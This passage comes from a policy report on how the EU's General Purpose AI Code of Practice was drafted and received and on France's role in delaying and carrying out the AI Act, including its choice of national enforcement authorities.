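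People who wanted a stricter Code protested against the third draft. Seven MEPs who had worked on the Act objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The French Coalition for Cultural Diversity complained that the draft had turned strict copyright obligations into "simple commitments". In May a French Senate committee adopted an opinion criticising the opacity of AI systems and the collection of creators' and journalists' data without their knowledge, which meant French institutions were pressing the Commission from different directions.

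Companies pushed for weaker rules. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Euronews (2025) reported that two campaign groups claimed large technology companies had better access to the drafting than others, and that the Commission denied this. The timing is consistent with industry pressure having weakened the third draft, but does not prove it. No evidence has surfaced that the French government asked for the change on fundamental rights.

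The Commission published the final text more than two months late. Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, who led the Parliament's working group on AI, welcomed it as a compromise but worried about how it would work in practice, according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*. Meta refused to sign on 18 July, as the law firm UGGC Avocats noted. Mistral signed, and Mensch had already softened his tone in March, when he told MLex that the regulation was "in a workable state" and that Europe had bigger problems (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*).

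Signing the Code is voluntary, but Meta must still meet the duties behind it and show in some other way that it complies. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, describe the Code as help for companies while other bodies develop technical standards. The Commission had not requested those standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research service, and only they would give companies a legal presumption of compliance. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their annual turnover, as *L'UE a mis en œuvre de nouveaux pouvoirs* explains.

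### The Paris summit, the AI Act delay and national authorities

At the AI summit in Paris on 10–11 February 2025, Macron announced $113 billion of investment in France and called for simpler rules, GZERO Media reported. In January 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *France seeks to split AI Act delay from changes* that Paris was looking for allies to divide a package of amendments in two, so that the EU could quickly postpone the duties for high-risk uses, due to start on 2 August, and take longer over deeper reforms. Other governments were sceptical, and the split apparently never happened. The European Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a single law that combines new deadlines with substantive changes,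 such as a ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs. The high-risk rules now start in December 2027 and August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", which suggests that France got the extra time but little of the deeper reform. O told the inquiry that he regretted the delay, especially where children are concerned.

France also had until 2 August 2025 to name the national authorities that enforce the Act. Its plan divides the work among several regulators by sector. The data protection authority, which reportedly wanted to lead enforcement, gets a large share, but the consumer protection authority, the DGCCRF, coordinates. The law firm Goodwin (2025) sees an advantage in the regulators' knowledge of their industries and a risk that they will interpret the same rules differently. According to the telecoms regulator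 Arcep, the government put the necessary provisions in a draft bill in summer 2025. The French Senate's *Ddadue 2026* (2026) records that a committee adopted the bill on 4 February 2026. By early December 2026, no confirmation had surfaced that France had finished naming the authorities. An undated guide from Agent Liability, a weak source, describes the process as unfinished and names the data protection and consumer protection authorities as the practical contacts in the meantime.
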